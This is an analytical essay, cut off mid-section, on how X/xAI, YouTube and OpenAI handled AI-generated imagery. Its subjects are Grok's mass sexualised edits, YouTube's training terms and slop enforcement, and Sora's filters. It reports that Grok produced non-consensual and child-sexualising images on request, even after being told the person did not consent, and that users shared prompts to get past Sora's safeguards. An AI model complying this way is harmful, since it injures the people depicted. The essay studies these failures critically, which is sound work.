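The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and sorted the sample with the help of an AI tool. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. CCDH classed 12,995 images in the sample (65%) as sexualised, and 101 (0.5%) as sexualised images likely to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 likely to show children.

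The second figure is much less precise than the 3 million, because it rests on only 101 images in the sample, each representing about 231 on X. When something is rare, the number that turns up in a random sample varies by chance with a standard deviation of about its own square root, which here is about 10. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations each way, from about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The same method puts the 3 million between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

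This range accounts only for random sampling error. Classification errors could matter more. If the tool wrongly flagged one image in a thousand as showing a child and nobody corrected the mistakes, that would add about 20 images to the sample and 4,600 to the estimate. Any images of children that the tool missed would make the estimate too low.

CCDH did not examine the prompts or whether anyone had consented, so its estimate of 3 million sexualised images made by Grok includes both altered photos of real people and pictures Grok invented from a text description. CCDH also defined "sexualised" broadly, to include any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count. The number of non-consensual images must be lower than 3 million by an unknown amount.

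The New York Times used a different method, running two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find pictures of women and the other to identify which were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The Times conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images in the nine days to 8 January, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Independent puts CCDH's figure for women at almost two million, close to the Times's estimate. Much of the difference between the Times's 1.8 million and CCDH's 3 million seems to come from whom each count included.

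The agreement between the two counts is useful because CCDH is not a neutral party. Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. Both counts still depend on software to recognise sexual images. X could check the counts against its own records. Neither count includes what people made privately in the app or on the website.

On the lower estimate, each day of delay let Grok post about 200,000 more sexualised images of women. X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. In CCDH's sample, 29% of the images that likely showed children were still on X on 15 January, at least a week after Grok made them. If the sample is representative, that is very roughly 7,000 images. Some images also remained available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts. Finding such material is usually the hard part of a host's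 job, but X could have started with a list of everything Grok's account had posted.

### What the Washington Post found inside the companies

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. They describe a company trying hard to catch up with ChatGPT. After leaving his government role in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", in meeting after meeting. It tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.

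The findings rest on evidence of very different strength:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Musk championed "user active seconds" | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| X's safety teams repeatedly warned management about sexual images of children and celebrities | Two unnamed people |
| X's safety teams had trouble finding the right team at xAI | Two unnamed people |
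| Grok met about 90% of requests to undress someone | One unnamed person's estimate |
| Staff had to accept exposure to sexual content | A document, confirmed by two former employees |
| Grok's AI companions had instructions to hold users' attention | Source code that the newspaper verified |
| Grok's daily downloads rose 72% | Sensor Tower, a market research firm |

Musk, xAI and X did not answer the newspaper's detailed questions. The newspaper's sources are unnamed, so readers cannot check what these people were able to see or whether they left on bad terms. Unnamed sources can still be right, and former employees have good reason to fear retaliation.

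xAI's safety team worked to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and rivals had dozens of people on similar work. The team may not have been responsible for policing sexual images. A small group of senior leaders handled other safety duties, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. xAI put its editing tools on X that same month.

X looked for child abuse images mostly by matching uploads against known ones, so its filters were bound to miss many of the new images Grok could produce.

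The documents are stronger evidence, but on a slightly different subject. They show that xAI deliberately moved into sexual content in 2025 and designed its companions (animated characters that users chat with) to keep people talking. A company can offer sexual material about imaginary adults and still forbid edits of real people. Common Sense Media also dates the misuse of Grok's account on X to the summer of 2025, which makes it harder to believe that nobody at xAI could have foreseen what happened in December.

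The 72% increase compares 1–19 January with the same days in December. Grok also rose in Apple's chart of free apps, from dozens of places below ChatGPT into the top ten. Musk celebrated the growth on X, and on 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement without mentioning the images. None of this proves that the images caused the growth. News coverage alone can make people try an app, and Musk was promoting a new model at the time. The growth also can't show what anyone intended before the launch.

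### What Musk and the company said

The first public admission appeared on Grok's own account in early January: "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot writes that account's posts, so this one is poor evidence of what the staff knew.

X's safety team put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". After the block of 14 January, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

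Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that he knew of "literally zero". His denial doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate, and leaves most of the complaint unanswered, because CCDH also counted children in swimwear and underwear. Musk added that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes produces something unexpected, which the company then fixes. Although people do look for ways around safeguards, hacking cannot explain most of what appeared on X, because ordinary users were getting these pictures with simple public requests.

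The safety team promised to hold people who requested a picture responsible in the same way as people who uploaded one. This is relevant to self-preference because the promise imposed nothing on the company's own account, which had published the requested picture. Neither count addresses whether X also left Grok's images up longer than similar images from other generators. Researchers could test this with the help of consenting adults by posting matched pictures from several tools and reporting them all the same way.

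### Lawsuits by victims, states and a former engineer

Three teenagers in Tennessee filed a class action in March 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). In August, a woman in Wyoming joined a lawsuit alleging that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from a photo of her as a child (Mullick, 2026, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*).

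Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was not giving safety enough priority in developing Grok. He alleges that xAI fired him for doing so in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). If his account is true, at least one warning came three months before the launch on X.

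On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI under their consumer protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) describes Virginia's case in more detail than Oregon's. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product", and that they misled the public in January about how far the new limits went. It says that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. That figure cannot simply be multiplied by CCDH's 3 million, because the number of violations has yet to be proved and the alleged offence is misleading consumers. Both complaints rely heavily on press reports, so they do not independently confirm the Washington Post or New York Times reporting they repeat.

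SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and has no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". In July it also brought its first case against a user, a man in South Carolina whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. By November it had brought at least three such cases. A user's guilt doesn't settle whether the company should have refused the request, since both can be at fault.

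### Growth, neglect or a gap between teams

Three explanations fit at least part of this evidence. Leaders may have knowingly accepted the risk in return for growth, they may have neglected safety without weighing it, or X and xAI may each have left the problem to the other. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. More staff and better testing would help if the cause was neglect. If each company left the problem to the other, they need one person who hears from both teams and can stop the generator. Neither remedy would do much if leaders preferred growth, and pressure would then have to come from outside.

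If leaders traded safety for growth, the evidence should show that warnings reached them before the launch, that they went ahead anyway, and that later limits preserved as much use as possible. If the cause was neglect, it should show thin staffing, little testing and real surprise, followed by a thorough repair once leaders paid attention. If the cause was a gap between teams, it should show that warnings got lost before reaching leaders, that the trouble was worst where Grok connected to X, and that Grok's own app, which xAI ran alone, was better controlled.

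The evidence from before the launch is inconclusive. The tiny safety team suggests neglect. The trouble X's staff had in finding a contact suggests a gap between the two companies, which is striking because they had merged in March. The warnings to management, if described accurately, count against both explanations, because someone with authority would have known of the danger. But the Washington Post does not say which managers received the warnings or whether any of them could have delayed the launch.

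The paywall of 8–9 January is the action critics most often cite as proof of greed. Virginia says "it simply made that generation profitable". In the threshold model, the paywall did raise what X stood to lose by refusing a request, because a refusal could now cost it a subscription. But there is also an innocent explanation, because restricting a feature to subscribers is quick, it cut the number of images, and payment details make abusers easier to trace. Less than a week later, X blocked the same edits for subscribers too, which makes little sense if the aim was to sell them.

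The company's accounts don't show which of these readings is right. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026) reports that revenue from subscriptions to Grok and X rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026. If 100,000 people had each paid $10 a month for three months of Grok just to keep making these images, they would have added $3 million, too little to notice in the total. Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the same quarter, which SpaceX blamed on an overhaul of its tools for advertisers. SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. The episode may well have cost more than it earned, though in December the company's leaders could still have expected a profit.

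The period after 14 January is more revealing, because the app and the website stayed more permissive than X. The whole company knew about the problem by then, and X had shown that it could block most such requests on its own service. Neglect is a poor explanation, because several governments were investigating and Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans. A gap between teams does not explain it well either, since xAI ran the app by itself. Most likely, the company chose to block the most visible uses and restrict private use less. Technical difficulty may explain some of the later failures, but it hardly explains why the model complied after a user had told it that the person did not consent.

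SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, lists a "Spicy" image mode among features "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved" output and warns that such modes could produce non-consensual imagery. The law requires companies to disclose risks like this, so the warning is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the prospectus does confirm that Grok's permissiveness was a product decision. After the scandal, xAI also advertised new safety jobs, which would be expected whether it was repairing earlier neglect or responding to pressure from regulators.

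The evidence supports the conclusion that the company deliberately allowed more sexual content than rivals did, had thin safety staffing before the launch, and decided in January to restrict Grok less in private than in public. It does not show that anyone weighed the harm to the women and children in the pictures against user growth and chose growth. It includes nothing like the Meta employee's refusal to punish advertising agencies because "the revenue impact is too high". If a document showing such a choice exists, the lawsuits may bring it out. The most useful records would be the review that approved the December launch, the warnings from X's safety staff with their dates and recipients, and the messages about why the first limit exempted paying users.

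## Checking what uploads are used for: YouTube and Google's video models

Grok often altered photos that other people had posted on X. Google uses its users' uploads earlier, to train the models themselves. Nearly every part of this system affects Mikhail Varshavski, a physician with more than 14 million subscribers who appears on YouTube as Doctor Mike. Google may train on his videos, it offers a generator that can produce a convincing doctor, and YouTube gives him a tool for finding fakes of himself. YouTube also decides whether a fake doctor can earn advertising money.

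### From upload to training data

When Varshavski uploads a video, he accepts YouTube's terms of service. They give YouTube a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable license" to use it, according to CNBC's *Creators say they didn't know Google uses YouTube to train AI*. "Royalty-free" means YouTube owes him nothing for the licence, and "sublicensable" means it can license the video to others.

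Google confirmed in 2025 that it trains on a subset of YouTube's videos, and told CNBC that it honours specific agreements with creators and media companies. It did not say how large the subset is or which videos it contains. YouTube holds about 20 billion videos. If the subset were 1% of them, a figure used here only for illustration, it would run to 2.3 billion minutes, which experts told CNBC is more than 40 times what competing models train on.

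YouTube said it had already disclosed the practice in an earlier blog post, which mentioned using content to improve the service through "machine learning and AI applications". None of the leading creators and intellectual property specialists CNBC interviewed had realised that this covered training Google's AI models.

It is hard to tell from a generated clip whether a particular creator's work went into the model. Vermillio, which sells people protection against AI copying of their likeness and work, compared a video by the YouTuber Brodie Moss with one from Veo 3. Its software gave the pair a similarity score of 71 out of 100, and more than 90 for the sound alone. Anything above 10 counts as meaningful. The scores are evidence of a close resemblance, but Veo could have learned the same style from similar videos by other people.

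Google then offers the generator to the people whose videos it may have trained on. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a paper on how people understand AI slop, notes that Google has built Veo 3 into Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Google also promises to cover the costs if someone sues a Veo user for copyright infringement over the output. Some creators are content with the arrangement. Sam Beres, who has 10 million subscribers, told CNBC he treats Veo as "friendly competition".

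### Who can refuse

Creators have more control over outside companies' use of their videos than over Google's:

| Use | Can the creator refuse? |
|---|---|
| Google trains its own models on the videos | No general opt-out; Google says it honours specific agreements |
| Outside companies train on the videos | Yes, and the setting is off by default |
| YouTube uses a selfie video to search for fakes | Yes, by not signing up for the tool |
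| YouTube uses the face data to improve that tool | Yes, through a separate optional consent |

YouTube at first presented the setting for outside companies as a way for creators to "express their interest", as Amjad Hanif, its head of creator products, put it in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*. By December 2025 millions had done so, with no promise of payment. YouTube's 2026 changes to its rules on faces, voices and payments did not let creators withhold their videos from Google's own training.

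PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into this arrangement on 9 December 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*, the Commission is concerned that creators must let Google train on their videos if they want to upload at all, that Google does not pay them for it, and that YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the same videos. The optional setting loosens that last restriction, though YouTube still controls the access. Opening a case does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

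A video service has an innocent reason to take a broad licence, because it needs to copy, caption and recommend what people upload. Keeping outside companies away also protects creators from having their work taken without permission. But neither reason requires Google to train a generator on everyone's videos. Technical difficulty is also a weak explanation for the missing opt-out, because YouTube already records each creator's choice about outside companies. Google could offer a similar choice for future models, even if it could not remove a video's influence from a finished one.

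### How likeness detection works

YouTube's likeness detection searches new uploads for the faces of people who have signed up. The June 2026 version of YouTube's help page describes the procedure. The person must be over 18 and submit a government ID and a short selfie video. YouTube checks the ID, which can take up to five days, and makes a template of the face from the selfie video and the person's own uploads. Its software scans each new upload once and compares the faces in it with the templates, so it may miss a fake that was on the site before the person enrolled.

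To do this, the software has to detect every face in a video, including those of children and of people who never signed up. YouTube says it immediately discards data on faces that don't match and that it cannot identify anyone who hasn't enrolled.

The enrolled person receives a list of possible fakes and, for each one, can request removal under YouTube's privacy rules, make a copyright claim, or archive the match and leave the video up. If they request removal, YouTube staff review the video and may see a still from the selfie for comparison. YouTube does not give the person's name to the uploader, according to PPC Land.

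The tool may flag real footage, such as a clip from one of Varshavski's own videos on somebody else's channel, which he could challenge only on copyright grounds. YouTube may also keep a fake because it is parody, satire or otherwise in the public interest. YouTube warned in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that "detection does not guarantee removal". This limit is sensible, since a politician could otherwise use the tool to delete mockery, but it leaves a good deal to YouTube's judgement. To check that judgement, an outsider would need to know how many requests YouTube rejects, why it rejects them, and which generators made the videos it kept.

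Varshavski, one of the early testers, reviews dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week. In CNBC's *YouTube's new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025), Hanif said few detected videos come down because most creators look at them and decide they don't mind. Agents and rights advocates thought confusion and lack of awareness were more likely reasons. Hanif did not provide accuracy figures, so the few removals could also mean the tool finds many harmless clips.

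Access to the tool has widened quickly. YouTube planned to offer it to all 3 million-plus creators in its partner programme by the end of January 2026. In March it added a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists, and in May it announced that everyone over 18 would get access within weeks (Android Authority, *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself*, 2026). The June version still searched only for faces, and the tool for detecting singing voices, announced in December, is for artists who opt in.

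Creators can't yet earn anything from fakes of themselves. Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material, lets a rights holder leave a copy online and take a share of its revenue. Hanif said in 2025 that YouTube was exploring something similar for people's likenesses.

### The dispute over face data

The people who most need likeness detection have to give Google a clear video of their face, tied to their legal name. Experts told CNBC in December 2025 that the tool's link to Google's general privacy policy would let the company train AI on this data. Under that policy, Google can use public content, including biometric information, "to help train Google's AI models and build products and features".

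YouTube replied that Google had never used creators' biometric data to train AI models. It said it used the data only to verify identity and run the tool, as its help page had stated since the launch. It would consider clearer wording in the sign-up form but would not change the policy.

Two of the critics were Dan Neely, who runs Vermillio, and Luke Arrigoni, who runs a similar company called Loti. Both said they would not currently advise clients to enrol. Their companies also find fakes for paying customers, so a free tool from YouTube is competition. Their argument can be checked against the documents, however, and the wording has changed since:

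| Document | What YouTube says about generative AI training |
|---|---|
| March 2026 announcement | The set-up data "is not used to train Google's generative AI models" |
| Help page, June 2026 | The data "isn't used to train Google's generative AI models without your consent" |

The June wording is weaker because it allows for training with consent. The optional consent on the same page covers only models for likeness detection, so it would not authorise training Veo, but Google could ask for broader consent later without contradicting the help page. On a separate page, YouTube says it does not train generative models on the recordings people make for AI avatars of themselves "except to address abuse or harm".

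None of this is evidence that Google has trained a generator on the selfies. But a promise about the selfies protects only a small part of what Google holds. Varshavski's face and voice are also in his videos, which Google can use for training under the terms of service. CNBC estimated that the subset used for Veo 3 could include several hundred hours of him. Google would still have his videos if he refused to enrol in likeness detection.

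### Who earns from AI slop

YouTube shares revenue from subscriptions and from advertising around videos with creators in its partner programme (The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026)). If a maker of AI slop gets into the programme, both the maker and YouTube therefore earn money on each popular video. If the maker uses Veo, Google may also gain a customer for its video generator.

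The best-known estimate of the sums comes from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. For its *AI Slop Report*, with data from October 2025, researchers searched the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country by hand for AI slop. *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025) gave the worldwide totals in the Guardian. Of 15,000 channels, 278 contained only slop. Those channels had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and brought in about $117 million a year.

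Kapwing had no access to anyone's accounts, so it estimated the $117 million from view counts, using the midpoint of the range that the statistics site Social Blade gives for each channel. The most viewed slop channel, Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million, or about $2.05 per 1,000 views. For a South Korean channel with 2.02 billion views, the rate was $2.00. Kapwing's total is therefore close to a view count multiplied by a fixed rate, but the true rate depends on where viewers live, how long the videos are and whether YouTube pays the channel at all. At 20 cents per 1,000 views, 63 billion views would bring in about $12.6 million.

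Even the higher figure is small for YouTube. If it kept as much as it paid out, its share would also be $117 million, well under 1% of its annual advertising sales, which are in the tens of billions of dollars. Removing the channels would lose YouTube even less, because many of their viewers would watch something else. But Kapwing counted only the slop channels that reached a national top 100, and smaller ones could add a lot.

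Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts YouTube showed it. The first 16 contained no slop, but 104 of the 500 (21%) were AI-generated. The Guardian called all 104 "AI slop", but Kapwing calls them "AI-generated" in this passage, which could include well-made videos. Kapwing counted 165 of the 500 as "brainrot", its word for compulsive, nonsensical videos made with or without AI.

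These 500 videos were not a random sample of what new users see, because YouTube chooses each video partly by how the viewer responded to earlier ones. A slight pause on one AI clip could bring many more. If the sample had been random, the 95% range for the AI share would be roughly 17% to 24%. A better study would open dozens of accounts in several countries and have all of them watch in the same way.

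Kapwing gains publicity from a striking result, but its products include AI-powered video tools, so it has interests on both sides of the argument. It acknowledged the main gap in its evidence, that only Google can tell whether the algorithm favours slop or there is simply a lot of it. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*, YouTube said it tries to connect people with high-quality content "regardless of how it was made".

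### What YouTube stops paying for

YouTube lets AI-generated videos earn money unless they are mass-produced. In July 2025 it changed the name of its rule on "repetitious" content to the "inauthentic content" policy. According to YouTube's text from June 2026, a channel's videos can earn money if the average viewer can clearly tell that they differ from each other. Reviewers judge the channel as a whole and can end all of its payments.

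YouTube's rewritten monetization rules took effect on 16 July 2026 (TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026)). They cover three categories: generic or repetitive content; "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, such as a series that keeps showing animals in exaggerated distress; and AI personas that pose as experts on sensitive topics, including an AI "doctor" who gives health advice.

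A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter, a news site about online video, "This is not a new policy." But the June text has no category for AI personas or off-putting content. If reviewers were already refusing to pay for both, creators were subject to rules that the policy did not state. The new wording also gives reviewers more discretion, because whether a video delivers "creative, educational, or other value" is harder to judge than whether two videos differ.

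Ending payments does little against some kinds of abuse. The first fake of himself that Varshavski found, on TikTok, promoted a "miracle" supplement, and someone who makes money selling supplements doesn't need a share of the advertising revenue.

YouTube may still earn money from a channel after it stops paying the creator. *YouTube ejecuta su purga algorítmica* (2026), an article on the Spanish news site Qué!, reported that ads keep running on demonetised channels. If so, YouTube can keep the creator's share as well as its own, at least until the creator gives up, and the number of demonetised channels would be weak evidence that YouTube is willing to sacrifice revenue. Deleting a popular channel is better evidence, because YouTube loses the channel's views.

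By contrast, YouTube says its December 2026 change for music, which excludes fully AI-made tracks from subscription payouts, leaves more money for human artists. It does not present the change as a saving for itself. Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) points out that these tracks can still earn advertising money. Hutchinson's *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (2026) connects the decision to YouTube's need for good relations with the music industry. Record companies can pressure YouTube in a way that most individual video creators can't.

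### What YouTube removes

YouTube has deleted some very popular channels. In December 2025 it terminated two that showed fake AI film trailers and had more than 2 million subscribers and a billion views combined, according to OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025). In January 2026 Kapwing found that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels were gone, of which 11 had disappeared completely and five had no videos left. Net Influencer, a trade publication, reports that the 16 had 4.7 billion views and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. Tubefilter (2026) put the number at 18 or more and noted that slop was still common on the site.

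Those 16 channels had about 7% of the views and 8% of the estimated income of Kapwing's 278 channels. Creator Handbook reports that YouTube attributed the removals to its rules on spam and deception, so they did not amount to a ban on slop. The removals came weeks after the Guardian's article, which suggests that publicity helped. YouTube has also acted directly on journalists' findings. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that YouTube removed 13 channels after an Indicator investigation in October 2025, then banned six and demonetised four after another in February 2026.

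DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (March 2026) described a coordinated network that used AI news presenters and made-up headlines about the war in Ukraine. One of the network's channels claimed that Russia had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

These cases may understate how often YouTube acts before outsiders complain, because channels it removes early never become news. Google's own research suggests that there may be many such channels. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system at "a major Online Video Platform" terminated 130,000 channels in six months. The system looks for groups of accounts that seem to have the same operator and publish similar AI content.

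The abstract of the paper by Mathur, Liu and colleagues does not name YouTube. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* describes YouTube as the likely platform but treats the paper as research rather than a confirmed description of the live site. The paper's full text does not include the 130,000 figure.

That text does explain how the system balances its two kinds of mistake. For sexual AI content, 95% of the items the system automatically flagged for enforcement broke the rules (its precision), and it flagged 68% of all the items that did (its recall). For every 100 violating items, it would miss 32 and wrongly flag about four others. For stories with computer-generated narration, it would catch 83 out of 100 violating items. Human reviewers can still catch some of what it misses.

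This 95% is an average over everything the system flags, so some individual cases may be much less certain. Meta's 95% threshold, by contrast, applied to each advertiser.

Mathur and colleagues say they set the thresholds high to avoid "censoring legitimate creators using AI tools". In the threshold model, this corresponds to a high *f*, the harm from a wrong removal. They also report that fewer than 1% of the system's decisions were overturned, but Fstoppers notes that this figure leaves out anyone who never appealed or who appealed and lost.

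Some creators who don't use AI say the crackdown has hurt them. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reports complaints from creators who never show their faces on camera. YouTube was also testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop, which could add to the problem if viewers mistake plain narration for AI.

### Generator business or difficulty at scale

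The volume of uploads explains much of YouTube's difficulty in catching violations. People add about 20 million videos each day, and a spammer can make endless versions of a clip that no simple matching system will recognise. *The Synthetic Gap*, another Google paper, acknowledges that signals of coordination often miss cases and that human investigators can't keep up. The system misses a third of violations and also angers innocent creators, which looks more like the result of a hard job than of YouTube deliberately sparing slop.

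Volume is a poor explanation for the biggest channels, though. Kapwing found its 278 by hand in public rankings. At ten minutes each, checking all 15,000 channels would take one person 2,500 hours, or little more than a year's work, so YouTube could easily have found them. But it also had to decide whether a monkey channel with 2 billion views is repetitive junk or something people enjoy, and its rules allow either answer. Advertising income gives YouTube a reason to delay that decision, but advertisers dislike appearing next to slop, which is a reason to decide sooner.

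Neither of these interests depends on owning a generator. If the generator business had influenced enforcement, YouTube would treat videos made with Veo more leniently than similar videos made with rival tools. Its payment rules contain no such exception, and the published removal figures do not separate videos by generator. Mathur and colleagues expect spammers to use new generators, and their two examples, Sora and Kling, both come from other companies. This could reflect a tendency to overlook Veo, but two examples are too few to show one. The wish to protect legitimate users of AI tools is just as ambiguous, since some of those users are Google's customers, but mistakes would hurt legitimate users whichever tool they used.

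The evidence therefore supports the criticism that YouTube was slow to deal with popular slop channels it could easily have found, but not the broader charge that Google's generator business has biased YouTube's decisions on slop. There is much better evidence that Google favors its own models in the terms for training, under which a creator can refuse every outside company but not Google.

Google could use its SynthID watermark, which can identify videos made with Veo, to test whether YouTube's enforcement favors channels that use Veo, though Mathur and colleagues list reading such watermarks as future work for their system. YouTube could take a sample of channels that its reviewers had examined under the repetitive content rule, use SynthID to find those whose videos were mostly made with Veo, and compare how often it stopped paying these channels and similar ones that used other generators.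 The reviewers would have to make their decisions without knowing which tool each channel had used.

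## Judging feeds built from a company's own generator: Sora and Vibes

Comparing Veo videos with videos from rival tools only works on a service that carries both. In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed made up almost entirely of AI videos that people make with the company's own tools. Meta named its feed Vibes, and OpenAI named its app Sora, after its video model. These feeds have no rival videos, so the company can't favor its own over them. An outsider can still check which videos the company lets its generator make, and whose objections lead it to change the rules. Sora is easier to check because OpenAI published its rules at launch and again six months later, just before announcing that it would close the app.

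### How Sora's filters worked

OpenAI introduced the Sora app on 30 September in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). People typed a description and received a short video with sound. They could also remix other users' videos or scroll through a feed of them. The app was free but required an invitation, and at first it was available only in the United States and Canada.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a technical document about the model's risks and safeguards, describes Sora's filters. Software first checked the user's request and could refuse it. If the request passed, the model made the video, and more software checked the frames, the speech and a written description of the scene. The video then had to pass a stricter filter to appear in the public feed.

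When a video is posted on an ordinary host, the generator's maker runs the first two checks and the host runs the third. OpenAI ran all three on Sora, so if it decided that users should not see a certain character, it could block videos of that character before they were generated. But it lost this control once a user downloaded a video that had passed the first two checks and posted it on TikTok or X.

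OpenAI's financial interest also differed from that of a company selling ads, because Sora carried no advertising and OpenAI paid for the computing power behind every free video. In the threshold model, *v* for a single video was probably negative, so refusing a request saved money. The incentive to be lenient came from growth, since familiar characters and famous faces attract users. OpenAI said it was not optimising the feed for time spent, and that its only revenue plan was to charge for extra videos when demand was too high. Three days later, its chief executive, Altman, wrote in *Sora update #1* that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation", because people were making far more videos than expected, often for tiny audiences.

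### What OpenAI tested, and what outsiders found

Before launch, OpenAI and outside testers wrote thousands of prompts designed to get around the rules. OpenAI ran them through a version of the model that follows any request, graded the videos, and measured how well its filters sorted them:

| Category | Violating videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
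| Banned political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual content using a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |

These are good results for one attempt, but people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 95.1% chance of being blocked, someone who tried 20 times to make a violent video would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.951²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI could penalise an account that kept trying, so this figure is only a rough guide.

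The categories tested are a bigger limitation. OpenAI reported no results for copyrighted characters, dead public figures or false news. It tested likenesses only in sexual content, so the results don't show how often Sora would put a real person into an ordinary scene without permission. Most of the problems in the following weeks came from these untested areas.

In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested Sora for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They asked for videos supporting 20 false claims, five of which came from Russian disinformation operations, and Sora produced videos for 16 (80%). With only 20 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. NewsGuard also chose the claims itself, so the figure is not a failure rate for everyday use. Nor does it contradict OpenAI's results, because OpenAI banned impersonation, scams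 and fraud but not false claims in general, and it warned that software cannot easily detect some kinds of deception.

Other findings are harder to reconcile with the system card. Researchers told the Guardian that Sora's safeguards were "not real" after they generated videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, according to RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025). Users also shared prompts for bypassing the filters on sexual content. A civil rights group found racist, homophobic and misogynist videos, which it blamed on the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate". A filter that blocks 97% of what a company classes as hate can still let through material outside that definition.

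### Copyrighted characters

OpenAI began with an opt-out rule for copyrighted characters. It told studios and talent agencies that their material might appear in Sora's videos unless they explicitly refused, according to CNBC's launch report, which Newsio (2025) reposted. OpenAI regarded such videos as fan expression. It gave the studios only a week's notice before the release, partly because it feared leaks, according to Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*.

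Users soon made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. On Friday 3 October, Newcomer published remarks by Varun Shetty, who led OpenAI's media partnerships, and they caused a stir. A few hours later, Altman posted a promise to give rights holders more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", and a share of future revenue. The Decoder reported that, around the same time, users noticed Sora was apparently blocking prompts for material such as *South Park*.

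The best-known objection, the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), came on 6 October, too late to have caused the change. In it, the studios' trade group insisted that OpenAI, not the rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement. But OpenAI already had reason to fear the studios. Lee and Masunaga, in *Hollywood-AI battle heats up*, note that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued two other AI companies, Midjourney and MiniMax, for copyright infringement. Altman gave a friendlier reason for the change, saying that many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to set limits. Both reasons may be true, since a studio can want a licensing deal and still threaten to sue.

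OpenAI blocked at least some famous titles within days, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for allowing them at launch, though a better one for allowing characters that users describe without naming. According to The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*, talent agents claimed that OpenAI had no staff dedicated to copyright safeguards when it released Sora 2 and added a few later. But the agents were in a dispute with OpenAI, and a general safety team could have handled copyright.

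### Living actors and dead public figures

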